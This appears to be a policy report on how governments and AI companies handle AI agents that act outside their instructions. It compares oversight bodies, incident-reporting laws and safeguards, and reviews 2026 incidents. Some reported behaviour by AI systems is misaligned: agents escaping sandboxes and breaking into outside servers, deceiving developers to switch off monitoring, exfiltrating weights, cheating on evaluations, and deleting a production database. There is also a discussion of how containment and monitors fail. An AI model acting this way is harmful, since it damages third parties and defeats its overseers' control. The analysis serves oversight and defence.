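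The focus on misuse also affects how developers are supposed to measure risk. The draft treats risk as depending partly on malicious actors' motives, resources and constraints, so a developer has to imagine such a person and ask what they could do with the model. It counts only marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what that person could already do. When an agent acts without instructions, there is no such person, so the comparison has no obvious baseline.

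The draft acknowledges that it leaves out other important risks, and it is reasonable for a guide to cover only one danger. The problem was that American developers had no equally detailed guide to loss of control until October 2026, 21 months after the draft, when NIST and two security agencies published guidance on control incidents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls that guidance the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of AI agents.

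By then the institute had changed its name twice. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

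According to the mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not mention loss of control, and it mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in AI systems from America's adversaries. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre: spreading the use of AI in the American economy, creating favourable conditions for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

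The centre's staff have nevertheless worked on loss of control. The centre has published a blog post about agents that cheat on evaluations, and it helped to write the October guidance. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and an agent that breaks into a server is a cybersecurity problem whether or not anyone instructed it to. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House also told NIST and the centre to help prepare for cases in which AI "systems fail" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

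NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. If NIST writes the second part, the same standing guidance will finally cover both misuse and loss of control.

### What CAISSI can do with $10 million

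CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that the AI Action Plan gave the centre 17 tasks. An even split of the budget would leave less than $600,000 a year for each. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated what the tasks would cost, argues that recognising the need for the centre does not equip it to do them.

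The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to the AI company Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director.

The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, though not all of it, since CAISSI co-authored the October guidance. The centre stopped issuing public reports on how safely certain AI systems perform. It gave no explanation, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre might be expected to test, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

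The centre's public output in 2026, judged by the headlines on NIST's list of AI news, gives only a rough idea of how it divides its effort. The list includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, an agreement to help the government evaluate AI before buying it, a report on monitoring AI systems after release and a joint exercise with the British institute. Only the October guidance is plainly about systems that act outside their instructions, but misuse doesn't dominate the list either. Much of it concerns adoption, measurement and competition with China.

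Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same report, describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to President Donald Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

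The centre has no permanent head and only voluntary agreements with developers. These weaknesses would hurt its work on any threat, including its assessment of the biological and cyber risks that its mission names, and a better threat model would not have corrected them.

### Britain names the risk but relies on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce on the most advanced models and then became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers gave it its current name in 2025. It kept working on loss of control after the change, although the word "security" suggests a human adversary. The institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes one team for safeguards against misuse and two for loss of control.

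The Safeguards Analysis team studies how to stop attackers from using AI for crime or taking over a harmless system by planting data or instructions. The Control team works on measures that should hold even if an AI system deliberately tries to defeat them. It tests these measures by having specialists use a stand-in model to play a hostile system. The Alignment team tries to make systems pursue what people intend, because the institute expects control measures to become unreliable once systems are capable enough.

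The institute separated this work because, in its words, "misuse safeguards are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs", meaning systems whose aims differ from what people intended. Two of the three teams work on loss of control, but the institute gives no staff or budget figures for any team, so the share of its resources going to that work is unclear. Some of its work, such as testing what new models can do, is relevant to both misuse and loss of control.

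Money is less of a problem in Britain than in the United States. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) reports that the British institute received £100 million in initial funding, with a commitment to maintain its 2024–25 level of annual funding until 2030. The Associated Press's comparison of the institute with CAISI, its American counterpart, implies that the British budget is now about $80 million a year.

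But the institute cannot compel a company to provide a model, change it or delay its release. It depends on developers to cooperate, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The Centre for Future Generations thought such rules could damage the institute's relations with companies or give it a useful backstop if a company broke a voluntary promise. Without binding rules, the institute could only try to persuade a developer to act if it discovered that a system evades control.

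### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. It opened in 2024 with €46.5 million from existing budgets. It enforces the EU's AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do so.

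The EU's code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. EU regulators have therefore considered more than misuse, at least on paper.

Since August 2026 the office has been able to enforce these duties. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply equally to loss of control and misuse.

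The office's ability to use them is less certain. The Centre for Future Generations reported that the office had no chief scientist and no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after it opened. The Centre suggested that the office might do better to concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific institution. That criticism dates from the office's first months, so it is weak evidence about its staff now. Staffing is a lasting difficulty, though, because a regulator needs people who can check a company's claim that its model would not evade control, and those people could usually earn far more at the company.

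### How California and New York define the harm

California's SB 53 of 2025 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers wrote in the act's findings that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, sets out what counts as a catastrophic risk. A model must materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it does one of three things:

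- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Helping to make a weapon is misuse, evading control is loss of control, and unsupervised crime could be either, depending on whether someone set the model to work. The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate uses the same words about evading control, so neither state built its law only around malicious people.

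The duty to report incidents is narrower than these definitions suggest. A Californian developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The act does not define "loss of control".

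New York's lawmakers first chose a lower threshold. Their June 2025 bill would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The final version lists loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

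A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting oversight, as quoted in a comparison of definitions for the research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The following table applies a plain reading of the three texts to invented events. No court has ruled on any of the texts.

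| Invented event | Loss of control under the federal bill? | Reportable under New York's 2025 bill? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's files against instructions | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers and does $10 million of damage without deceiving its developer | Yes | Probably | No |
| An agent deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, outside a test | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
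| An agent's uninstructed action injures one person | Yes | Only if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Yes, if it counts as loss of control |

The break-in is the most troubling case. It would be a control incident under the October guidance, but that guidance is voluntary. A high reporting threshold saves regulators from handling many trivial reports, and Stix and colleagues warn that a loose definition could lead to "crying wolf". But a regulator that hears mainly about deaths and injuries won't hear about the near misses it could learn from with the least harm.

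Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to contain. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. On this scale, the federal bill's definition includes deviations, while California's $1 billion threshold is well into the bounded range. The researchers also found that the EU code does not require loss of control to be irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large panel of experts, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. A company could therefore have an incident that counts as loss of control under the EU code but not under the report's definition.

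Grading would let lawmakers set a different duty for each level, such as a brief confidential notice for a deviation and an immediate report for anything harder to contain. With a single threshold, they have to choose between too many reports and too few.

### Deadlines and penalties

California's Office of Emergency Services, which already deals with natural disasters, receives the reports. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Large developers will pay for that office through a levy. In both states,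 large developers must submit summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because loss of control could begin before a company releases a model.

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, after lawmakers cut the original maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The EU's 3% maximum would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in revenue. Only the European penalty is large enough by itself to affect a decision about releasing a model, although a company can commit several violations and bad publicity may cost it more than any fine.

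Both states also require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which cover more than misuse. Stix and colleagues note that some companies had already promised to assess abilities that could let a system escape human control. Google DeepMind's framework covers abilities that could "undermine human control", and OpenAI has discussed the subject in the reports it publishes with its models. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to cover models that circumvent oversight during internal use. But each company still sets its own thresholds, and the Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but did not explain how the government would monitor it.

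### Powers without tested methods

A regulator with the right to examine a model still needs a test that shows whether the model would evade control. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. To catch such mistakes, an examiner has to look at every step the agent took.

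Monitoring after release is also unsettled. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the research on the subject. NIST (2026) published the resulting report, NIST AI 800-4, in March. It lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance on methods. The AI Security Institute similarly describes AI control as a nascent field. It wants test environments that look more like the inside of an AI company, and better estimates of how accurately people can spot unsafe behaviour under time pressure.

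Stix and colleagues suggest that, until these methods mature, governments start by regulating an AI system's surroundings, because nobody yet understands well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. An inspector can already check whether a system runs in a power grid or a travel agency, what tools it has and what it may do without human approval. Regulating these would limit the damage if the system tried to evade control, though it wouldn't show whether the system would try.

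Tests for misuse have serious problems too, so weak methods of testing for other threats are not evidence of a bias towards misuse. The draft NIST AI 800-1 lists seven problems with misuse tests. For example, testers cannot easily imitate a criminal's skills and resources, and test results may not carry over to real life. The draft also calls safeguards against misuse "often brittle", since a model may comply with a harmful request if somebody rewords it.

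### Where the charge of a misuse bias holds

| Body | Does it name loss of control? | Powers over developers | Resources | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Not in its mission or priorities, though it helped write the October guidance | Voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | Risk not named, and no powers |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Yes, with two teams | None in law | About $80 million a year | Risk named without powers |
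| AI Office (EU) | Yes, as one of four systemic risks | Can evaluate models, require changes and fine companies | €46.5 million at its start | Powers without tested methods |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Yes, in SB 53 | Receives mandatory reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties | Part of an existing state agency | High reporting threshold and untested methods |
| RAISE Act office (New York) | Yes, in the act | Similar, from January 2027 | Levy on large developers | The same as California's |

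The criticism that governance bodies are built around misuse applies most strongly to NIST AI 800-1 and CAISI's stated priorities. The draft guidance left out a danger that the government had already named, and an omission in Washington matters more than one elsewhere because most leading AI companies are American. Still, the October guidance shows that officials could add the missing danger without a new law. Concentrating on "demonstrable" risks was a reasonable choice for a very small centre while there was little evidence of loss of control. It became harder to defend once agents had begun to act outside their instructions in ways that companies could document.

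Britain's institute, the EU code and both state laws all explicitly name loss of control, so the charge that they are built around misuse does not hold. But naming the threat does not show that the bodies are ready for it. The EU's powers are only a few months old, and New York's have not yet taken effect.

California must publish an annual summary of reported incidents starting in January 2027. If the first summary contains no cases of loss of control, readers won't know whether none occurred or whether developers had no duty to report them, as with the invented break-in.

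## Which misuse safeguards still work when no person intends the harm

Companies that sell access to AI models defend against misuse by testing what a model could help a criminal do, checking who their customers are, training the model to refuse harmful requests, banning accounts, guarding the model's weights and passing serious cases to the police. Most of these measures respond to something a malicious person does. When an AI agent departs from its task and no one intended harm, some of them are never triggered, while those that don't depend on a malicious person work as before.

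### A customer's request and an agent's detour

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a customer asks a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers, to help him break into a hospital's network. He has an account, a payment method and a history of earlier requests.

In the other case, an employee of the same company tests an unreleased agent by telling it to solve a set of security puzzles. The agent finds a route from the test environment to the internet and uses it to enter another firm's server, looking for something that would help with the task. Nobody has asked for anything harmful, the agent has no customers yet, and the only account involved belongs to the company.

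### From uplift tests to the police

An uplift test measures how much extra ability to do harm a person gains from using a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance asks developers to write "threat profiles" before training begins, describing who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm would follow. This is the right preparation for the customer's request, but it is only partly useful for the internal test. A model's ability to break into well-defended servers is a warning no matter who starts the attack. But a threat profile begins with a malicious person, so it gives developers no reason to ask what the agent would do with an innocent task and an unguarded route to the internet.

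Timing is also a problem. The draft recommends measuring a model's abilities both during and after training, but it ties the main decision about safeguards to deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. A test completed just before release can't protect anyone during that period. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

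*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that no test before deployment can detect what it calls an agentic insider. This is true only because the survey defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation but not afterwards. We can't infer from this definition how many agents are like that. The agents that caused the best-known incidents of 2026 misbehaved while companies were evaluating them.

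Identity checks screen customers. A company can ask customers who they are and why they want the model, and can reserve its most capable systems for people it has vetted. This may deter would-be intruders, or at least help the police identify them. In the internal test, the agent is started by an employee who has already passed every check, so the checks do not guard against what the agent then does.

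Joint guidance from security agencies also advises developers to identify each AI agent with its own cryptographic keys, according to TechInformed. It advises operators to keep a trusted registry and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. The owner of a system can then tell which agent took an action, but not whether the action was part of the agent's assigned task.

Refusals and classifiers respond to harmful content. A refusal is a response the model is trained to give, while a classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers. Either may stop the customer who mentions a hospital, unless he disguises what he wants. The employee only tells the agent to solve some puzzles, so the request contains nothing harmful to refuse. A classifier that screened the agent's actions might notice attack code, but the testers expect to see that in a security exercise.

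The company may also have removed these safeguards. Delaney and colleagues describe "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack the filters applied to public ones. Developers have a good reason to make them, since they cannot measure what a model can do if it refuses the task. The government's October guidance on control incidents is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to the cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Refusals and classifiers can therefore be weakest when the company knows least about the model.

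An account ban needs a record that links misuse to an account, and it stops the customer only until he opens another. In the internal test, the company would be banning its own employee, so the nearest equivalent is to withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by the standards institute NIST noted that an agent may have access to many connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. They discussed cutting off everything the agent has authority to use. Removing access is therefore still useful, but the company needs a reason other than a customer's bad record.

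Safeguards on model weights work much the same way whoever threatens them. The draft guidance suggests limiting access within the company, requiring two people to approve it, and blocking large transfers of data. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that holds them. A complete copy would take 100 days to leave, whether a thief or an AI agent was sending it.

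However, the draft mainly addresses intruders and disloyal staff. It generally defines unauthorised access as access by someone who has not been granted it, but an agent that helps train other models may need legitimate access to sensitive systems. The EU's Code of Practice, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, addresses this directly by requiring protection against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". Exfiltration here means the removal of the model's weights.

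Law enforcement needs a culprit, and deterrence needs a culprit who fears punishment. A customer who misuses an AI agent may meet both conditions. Nobody can prosecute the agent itself, and there is little reason to rely on threats to keep it within its limits, but a government can still deter the company. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report runaway agents immediately or face the consequences, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Such threats may persuade a company to spend more on isolation and monitoring before a test, but they cannot stop an agent during one. Liability alone may also give a company a reason to keep quiet about a near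 miss, so a penalty for late reporting is a sensible addition.

| Safeguard | Signal it needs | Customer asks for help with an intrusion | Agent reaches an outside system during an internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift tests before release | A dangerous ability and a person who might use it | Engages | Partly, if the company tests early enough |
| Identity checks | A customer | Engage | Do not engage |
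| Refusals and classifiers | A harmful request or answer | Engage, unless he disguises the request | Rarely engage, and the company may have removed them |
| Account bans | An account with a record of misuse | Engage once the company notices | Do not engage, but withdrawing the agent's access does a similar job |
| Protection of weights | An attempt to reach or copy the weights | Not needed, because he only uses the hosted model | Engages only if the agent tries to copy them |
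| Law enforcement and deterrence | A culprit who fears punishment | Engage if the police can identify and reach him | Affect only the company |

### Safeguards that do not need a culprit

The measures that would have helped most in the internal test come from ordinary computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a user or program gets only the access that its task requires. An agent solving puzzles inside a closed environment does not need the open internet. The October guidance recommends that operators list the few outside addresses an agent may contact, block all others, and send the permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. It also recommends discarding each computing environment after one use, so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for a later run. These measures would probably have left the invented agent no way out, whatever it was trying to do.

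Isolation can fail, so operators also need logs and alarms. National Law Review lists four layers to monitor: the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network. Agents should not be able to reach the monitors or the logs. Operators can also plant "canaries", decoys outside an agent's permitted area that raise an alarm if the agent touches them. Operators don't need to know why the agent is there to use canaries, but someone has to define a clear boundary before the test starts.

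A fast response matters more with agents than with a human intruder. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Suppose 500 copies of an agent each take one action every two seconds. If an employee needs ten minutes to read an alert and stop them, each copy takes 300 more actions, for a total of 150,000. An automatic shutdown that takes ten seconds cuts the total to 2,500. The October guidance accordingly calls for automatically stopping the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Operators should restart only after checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

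How far these measures can be trusted is disputed. AI as Normal Technology concludes that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But it does not consider the control of agents a solved problem, and it expects today's methods to fall behind unless companies invest in better ones. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies moved quickly to contain agents while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged. These positions are compatible, because containment can stop an agent that nobody is monitoring, but if it fails, the company may learn of the failure only from the victim.

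TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the four layers of monitoring leave out the access permissions and tokens an agent uses once a business has put it to work. The systems the agent enters keep their own records of these, and those records are independent evidence. The writer helps run a security company, so he has a stake in the subject, but he is right that an agent's own account of what it did should not be the main evidence.

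### The agent as an insider

Governments already have programmes for people who do harm with legitimate access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that American agencies should extend these programmes to AI models. The official definitions they quote describe an insider as someone with authorised access who uses it "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. This covers spies, but also people who are careless or believe they are doing right. An AI agent can meet the definition without anyone establishing its intent.

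The programmes themselves are narrower. Most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", because their drafters had only humans to worry about. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap, and it has become more important as agencies put models on classified networks. They propose to adapt the existing measures roughly as follows:

- Agencies judge people who will see classified material against a common set of criteria. They would test a model in the circumstances of its intended use, looking for signs that it would abuse its access.
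- They vet cleared staff continuously and monitor activity on classified networks. They would likewise monitor a model throughout its service, and report and block any attempt to overstep.
- They would add controls that should hold even if a model gets past both the tests and the monitors.

The most useful proposal is to stop relying on a single check at the start. An agency that tests a model only at purchase can miss problems that appear later, just as an employer can if it checks references but never reviews the employee's work.

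Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. An agency may have thousands of copies of one model, and they may all share a fault. This undermines a favourite protection against insiders, the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. Suppose each reviewer has a 1% chance of approving something harmful. If the two judge independently, both get it wrong once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and always repeats its mistakes, the rate is once in 100, the same as with one reviewer. If the copy repeats the mistake half the time, the rate is once in 200. The October guidance reduces this danger by advising investigators to check key facts with humans and with models from a different family.

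Motive is the other weak point in the comparison. Delaney and colleagues sort evidence about disloyal employees and misbehaving models into means, motive and opportunity. Evidence of an employee's motive comes from vetting and records of security violations. For a model, they suggest tests that offer it a tempting chance to misbehave, records of its cheating on tasks, and studies of its internal workings. These can show what a model tends to do, but it is much less certain what the model wants, if it wants anything.

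*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if an agent has no motivation, the dangers that depend on scheming may never arise. Such an agent can still do great damage. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. A narrower permission would have prevented the damage whatever the agent's reasons. An insider programme that waited for proof of motive would repeat the mistake of the Prevent officers who closed cases because they could find no ideology.

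The differences between AI models and people sometimes favour the defender. A company can test a model with the same temptation thousands of times, keep an exact copy of it as evidence and watch everything it does, none of which an employer could do to its staff. But ExecutiveGov reports that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators can struggle to reproduce an incident even when they have the model. Still, companies and agencies would waste these advantages if they copied human vetting too closely.

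### Apollo's playbook for loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a way to limit the danger without first determining an AI system's goals. In it, Stix and colleagues derived the three degrees of loss of control described earlier (deviation, bounded and strict) from a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

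The paper set out to rate each scenario on its severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). It drew the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion threshold American officials used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. On money alone, California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage falls just short of that line. The paper classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded loss of control and the other four, all about human extinction, as strict.

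None of the 12 scenarios fell below the line, and the researchers infer that "loss of control" should not cover smaller events. The inference is weak because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones, and even the cheapest of these would cost about $30 billion. The researchers also used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so their two scales measure the same thing. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect. It doesn't adequately capture the case of an agent that does little damage but that nobody can shut down, which may be the event a government most needs to hear about.

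The hypothetical agent that entered another firm's server would count as a deviation unless it did enormous damage. The playbook sets deviations aside after its first chapter, though it calls some of them possible "canaries in the coal mine". Its practical advice, to regulate an AI system's surroundings, would still help with deviations. That advice covers three things that people decide about the system.

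**Deployment context** is the combination of a place and a use. Transcribing old documents for the military is a different context from helping it select targets. Officials should decide whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

**Affordances** are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. For each one, officials should ask whether the task needs it and what else it would let the system do.

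Permissions determine what a system may do with its affordances. An agent may be able to open and read a social media site but not be allowed to post. Officials should grant the minimum permissions necessary and weigh any gain in convenience against the loss of human oversight. They should also consider that a future system might persuade people to grant it more.

In the internal test, these questions would have come up before the agent started, because the playbook counts AI research and development as a high-stakes context. The puzzles did not require the internet, and nobody had a reason to let the agent enter an outside server. The company would not have needed to predict whether the agent would misbehave.

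The advised restrictions also make a system less useful. This loss will grow as systems become more capable, so companies and governments will want to relax the restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if anything triggers it. They think it highly unlikely that a loss of control could then be avoided forever, because every such system would have to run for its whole service life without a serious fault.

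The argument includes no probabilities, and its conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of an event is a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better safeguards halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total chance always stays below 2%. The argument is best read as a warning against treating a few quiet years as proof of safety. It supports delaying the state of vulnerability where possible and keeping several layers of defence in place if it comes.

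### When a person starts it and the agent goes further

The cases of the customer and the agent under test are simple, but real events can combine them. Suppose the customer persuades a hosted agent to break into the hospital, and the agent then enters the network of a medical supplier that he never mentioned. On a plain reading of the October guidance, the first break-in is not a control incident, because a malicious person directed it, but the second may be one. A misuse team would ban the customer, report him to the police and close the case. The agent would still be working for other customers and might overstep an honest person's instructions in the same way.

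An attacker can also manipulate someone else's agent. TechInformed describes the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with few privileges induces to do what they could not do themselves. The logs may look legitimate because the action carries the agent's identity. The October guidance treats such actions as instructed and so excludes them, which the TechRadar article describes as a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for researchers studying whether agents depart from their tasks unprompted, but it does not help a security officer during an attack, who may not learn for weeks whether anyone was behind it.

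In other cases, the instruction is innocent but careless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts Anthropic's explanation of an exercise in which the prompt told its model there was no internet access and set no boundaries. The model treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise. Clearer instructions might have prevented this. A network that was actually closed might have too, and that safeguard does not depend on every employee writing a careful prompt.

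An AI system can also influence people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compares a safety argument for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, with the British government's guidance on human insiders. It finds that the argument covers sabotage by an AI system but leaves out an AI system that influences employees, trains a disloyal employee or helps an outsider get in. According to the paper, such omissions in a real safety case might show that its writers had chosen the wrong risks to study.

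Organisations that handle misuse and loss of control separately need a rule for cases that involve both. It is safest to contain the agent first, since withdrawing its access and preserving the logs are the right steps whoever was responsible. Investigators can then establish separately what each person asked for and what the agent did beyond that. If they stop at the first culprit they find, they may never examine the agent, or may miss a person who misled it.

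## How institutions handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their AI models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. The public cases can show how long companies took to act on what they saw and whether anyone had a duty to report it, but not how often agents escape, because they include only the escapes that somebody noticed and disclosed.

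### OpenAI's 46 days of warning

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to contain the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, press coverage, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

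| Date | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and an OpenAI team notices | −46 |
| 4 July | Agents overload an internal service and cause an outage, and OpenAI revokes the stolen credentials and patches the flaw they used | −7 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | +5 |
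| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | +9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | +10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | +46 |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew who was behind it. According to Willison, OpenAI found out when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, because the attacker had used them.

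OpenAI responded to the outage on 4 July by closing the flaw the agents had used, but they then got out through a different one in the same software. An earlier warning had given the company a better opportunity to act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this warning among several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

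OpenAI therefore did badly compared with what a company with the right threat model and the same resources could have done. Its own staff had seen the agents on the internet, and pausing the tests would have done little harm compared with what followed. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone, 2026) quotes the company's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company adds that this is clear with hindsight, which is fair, since nobody outside knows how many other alarms its staff were handling in May. But the signal was unambiguous, because the agents had reached the internet from an environment designed to keep them off it.

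OpenAI also reports that the guardrails on its commercial systems would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Blocking the agents' actions would have spoiled a test of what the models can do, but guardrails that only alert a person would have interfered much less, so the company could have monitored the models while testing them. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, which suggests that the team that noticed the escape had no quick way to get the tests stopped.

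### How long the other cases took to come out

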